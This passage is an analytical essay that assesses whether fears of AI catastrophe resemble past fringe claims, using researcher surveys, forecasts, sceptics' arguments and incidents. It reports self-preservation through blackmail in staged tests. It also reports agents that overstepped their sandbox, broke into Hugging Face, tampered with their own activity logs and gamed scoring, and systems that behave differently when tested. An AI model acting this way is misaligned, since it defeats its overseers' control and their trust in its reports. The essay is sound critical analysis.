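The evidence for the first accusation is mostly about timing. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, while newspapers carried many warnings of extinction. But the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 could have excited investors and frightened researchers without either group influencing the other. Some executives signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, as did many academics who had no AI products to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, left Google that year so that he could criticise technology companies freely, which suggests that his warnings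 were not meant to advertise their products.

The second accusation has somewhat better evidence, though less than the comparison with tobacco suggests. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's employment agreements stopped staff from warning officials about safety risks. If they were right, at least one company wanted less public discussion of danger. When California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, he said it might burden the state's AI companies. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, dismissed predictions about future AI as speculative and said present problems deserved full attention. But Clegg may have believed what he said. Gebru and Cegłowski, both fierce critics of the technology industry, also doubt the danger.

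Unlike the cigarette makers, the AI companies have not all taken the same side in public. While Clegg was playing down the danger, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, was calling for an international body on AI modelled on the IPCC. Readers therefore can't decide which view to distrust by asking what "the industry" wants. An executive's words about his own product are weak evidence in either direction, and giving up a job or a profit to act on them is more informative.

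Nothing in the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues review resembles the cigarette makers' internal memos, but those stayed secret for decades.

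## AI risk compared with the cases on expert opinion, tests and forecasts

People who compare AI risk with cults, coffee or cigarettes can always pick the past case that suits them. A fairer comparison uses features an outsider can check without judging the argument, such as how many specialists accept a claim and whether its predictions came true.

| Claim | Specialists who accept it | Advocates | Checkable predictions | Answer to critics | Who gains |
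| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velikovsky's comet, Hancock's lost civilization | Almost none | Outsiders, with rare exceptions | Few, and the important ones failed | Critics repress a memory (Velikovsky) or cling to preconceptions (Hancock) | Authors, publishers, broadcasters |
| Someone else wrote Shakespeare's plays | About 6% of professors see good reason for doubt | Mostly lawyers, writers and amateurs | Hardly any; counts of writing habits went against Oxford | Scholars built the dates around Shakespeare | Authors, in a small way |
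| Mass famine by the 1980s | Many shared the worry, few the dates | Scientists, some of them in the field | Yes, and they failed | The forecast was premature | Authors, campaigners for population control |
| Smoking, carbon dioxide or HIV is not to blame | Very few | Scientists, mostly from other fields | Rare; sponsors asked for more research instead | The question is still open | Companies that sell the product (not for HIV) |
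| Drifting continents, ulcer bacteria, ozone loss | A minority at first, later nearly all | Mostly insiders | Yes, and they succeeded | New evidence | Few; makers of CFCs stood to lose |
| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | About half of surveyed AI researchers see a chance of 10% or more | Insiders and outsiders | Some, with misses in both directions | Critics haven't engaged, or a system may hide its aims | Companies, campaigners and critics all have something at stake |

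AI risk looks least like a fringe theory in its support among specialists. But the last row is about the modest claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty has much less support.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

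In the main question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, which can make the median jump. Older surveys asked about the effects of machines that outperform people at everything, so they aren't quite comparable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 5%, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of 2% from 296 researchers in 2019. Researchers were already taking the possibility seriously before ChatGPT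 was released.

With a response rate of only 10%, the result could be biased. If researchers who saw a chance of at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share among everyone invited would be about 34%, not 51%. That would still be far higher than the share of Egyptologists who accept Velikovsky. The group also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

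Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways and got similar answers. That shows that the exact wording mattered little, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because people who dislike the whole approach may not reply.

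One of the four questions gave an odd result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to result from people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the ways this could happen, so its answer should be lower, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Researchers seem to find a disaster more likely when the question describes how it happens.

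Their date estimates are no more consistent. In the latest round, the median date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2098, though the two outcomes sound similar.

In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. In the latest round, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. That low figure is compatible with the risk estimates, since someone can put the chance of disaster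 at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

Specialists have no consensus on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They are also split on the pace of development. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### Smaller and more alarmed groups

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI follow human values, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

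Others gave higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging estimates like these would make no sense because their deadlines and conditions differ.

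Irving's estimate comes from a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, notes that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

Self-selection can make a large difference to estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it began. That was about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

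A high risk estimate can also be for something much milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" included a financial loss of $100 billion. The 2030 deadline makes the forecast easier to check. If the experts are right and nothing changes, about two of the 18 catastrophic outcomes should happen by then on average, whether or not the risks are connected.

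A newer poll is too small to add much. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and about 8% found it not at all plausible. Even if the sample was random, the 30% figure could be off by nine points either way.

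### The September paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of the argument's third step. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI systems are taking over the work of AI research. If better systems do this work better, they may produce still better systems, and years of progress could take months.

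The main obstacle is diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe this with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In a simple version of the model, by the time software is eight times as efficient, the pace of progress has doubled if *r* is 1.5 and fallen to about 60% of its starting level if *r* is 0.8. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

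Chan and colleagues admit that many things could prevent or slow an explosion in AI progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that the explosion won't happen if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have to. Training a new model can take three months or more. Nobody has measured which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but is probably approaching it.

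Their evidence of automation comes largely from the companies. Anthropic says that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Outsiders can't check that figure, so the paper's first recommendation is that governments require companies to report such numbers.

The paper says that AI systems beyond human control could, at the extreme, marginalize or extinguish humanity, but it calls this uncertain and gives no probability of catastrophe. It therefore doesn't show that the 22 people who signed it expect catastrophe.

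### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. A reader therefore can't settle this dispute by comparing their prizes. LeCun argues that language models learn mostly from text and lack a working model of the physical world, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will design the goals of future machines and build in limits.

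If LeCun's first point is right, the danger is delayed but not removed, because he himself is trying to build machines that overcome the limitation. His point about dominance doesn't fully answer the argument, which doesn't assume that a system wants to dominate anyone. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a related objection in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, saying she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She may be right, but a system can understand a value without acting on it.

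Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable reasoners and that scale alone won't fix them. He doubts that superintelligence will come soon but takes harm from AI seriously, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Rapid progress has challenged his technical claim. Chan and colleagues say that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could only complete tasks that took seconds. But the paper also reports that systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which supports him on reliability.

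Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the fullest alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to be redesigned around it. Inventions have to become products, and people then have to change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a sudden jump in laboratory scores doesn't produce a sudden change in the world. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people have become powerful mostly through their tools and institutions, and can use AI to strengthen their control over AI.

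Chan and colleagues accept part of this, writing that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. The disagreement is about whether a dangerous system would have to wait for society to adopt it, as a medical AI has to wait for hospitals. A system that breaks into computers does not need to be adopted in this way.

The split may partly reflect where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Company staff see systems that outsiders don't, but they also chose to work where people expect AI to become very capable.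 We can't tell from 25 interviews which of these explains more of the difference.

### What tests and incidents have shown

In 2025 the evidence about how AI systems misbehave came mostly from staged situations. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's e-mail, and some of them came across information that they were about to be replaced. Models from every developer sometimes chose to do harm, including by blackmailing an executive. But Anthropic had designed the tests so that a model could achieve its goal only by doing harm, and it reported no such behaviour in ordinary use.

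An unstaged incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on hacking tests, each agent supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents left messages for one another on a makeshift board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own actions, according to Chan and colleagues. SMARTmania reports that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

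The incident fits the first two steps of the argument quite well. The agents pursued a good score, which was not what their makers wanted, and they acquired access because it helped them get one. Their attempt to alter records is a weak version of the fourth step, resistance to correction. The incident provides no evidence about the fifth. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so hacking was already their task, and OpenAI was able to stop them.

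*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes. It finds the greatest uncertainty in how a severe disruption would become permanent. Tests also cover only some tasks, and showing that a system can do harm doesn't show that it tends to. These gaps are reasons for more testing, but they aren't evidence of a hidden danger.

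The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, said that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. It appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It also warned that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use.

That warning makes the AI risk argument difficult to test. If a system behaves badly in a test, that counts as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, a worried researcher can say that it knew it was being tested. Velikovsky similarly counted his critics' anger as support for his theory. A researcher who uses this explanation without checking it is making the same mistake, but it can be checked, for example by looking for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test, or by comparing its behaviour where it has no reason to suspect one.

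Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the general objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid resembling religious arguments. She is right about the claim that everyone will die, which nobody could confirm afterwards. But her objection doesn't apply to the steps before it. For example, a measured value of *r* well below 1 would be strong evidence against the third step.

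### The record of the forecasts

The best-known AI forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and humanity may lose control soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, led the team, and Scott Alexander was a co-author.

The date in the title *AI 2027* was less firm than it looked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and other authors' medians were later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030.

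Early in 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months. Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had described a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model did. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, some newspapers exaggerated the change in the team's forecast by comparing the year it had earlier called most likely with its new median.

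The forecast then moved back to 2027. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes the team's November 2026 update, whose title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is better than calling it premature, as Ehrlich's defenders did with his. But a date that moves several years later and back again within about a year should have wide error bars. The main prediction can't be checked until the end of 2027.

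Forecasters who expected slower progress have also been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave an AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. One wrong forecast about mathematics doesn't refute these low estimates, but it weakens them, because part of the case for a low risk is that progress will be slow.

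The institute's later panel of experts is no closer to agreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30%. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies.

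The individual forecasts of extinction are hard to grade. If people are still here in 2036, that will count only slightly against Hubinger's estimate of just over 10%, because it gave survival a chance of about 90%, compared with 100% from a forecast of no risk. Survival would count far more against Williams's forecast of 70% within three years, but only if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down. If they slow it down, his forecast can't be tested.

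### Who gains in 2026

Coxon insisted that the researchers' fear "is not a marketing stunt". NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* gives some evidence for this. After the Democrats won the American midterm elections in November 2026, investors feared more regulation, and shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell by 9.3% and 17.3% in one day. Warning of extinction is poor marketing if it leads to rules that cost the industry money. But the Democrats had also campaigned on jobs and electricity bills, so concern about safety rules was not the only cause of the fall.

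Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that level of risk absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. People outside the companies may ask whether he could easily conclude that it doesn't.

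### Experts on systems nobody has built

Nobody has the track record on superhuman machines that Goldman would look for in an expert. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

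Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can sometimes count similar past events or calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do, but neither is available here. That leaves their own judgment, which deserves trust if it has proved accurate on comparable questions, and no comparable question has been settled. This is a strong argument against relying on anyone's exact number, and it applies equally to a confident 0.1%.

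The claim also raises questions for different specialists. Machine-learning researchers know best whether training gives a system the goals its makers intended, economists who study innovation are better placed to judge diminishing returns, and whether a machine could create a plague is a question for microbiologists. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right and that the attempt would more likely fail. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, answered that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing the virus.

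Xing is a better authority than Larsen on how viruses behave in a laboratory, but neither has experience that shows whether a superhuman planner could learn the necessary skills from books or talk a skilled person through the work. There are no specialists on that kind of question for readers to defer to.
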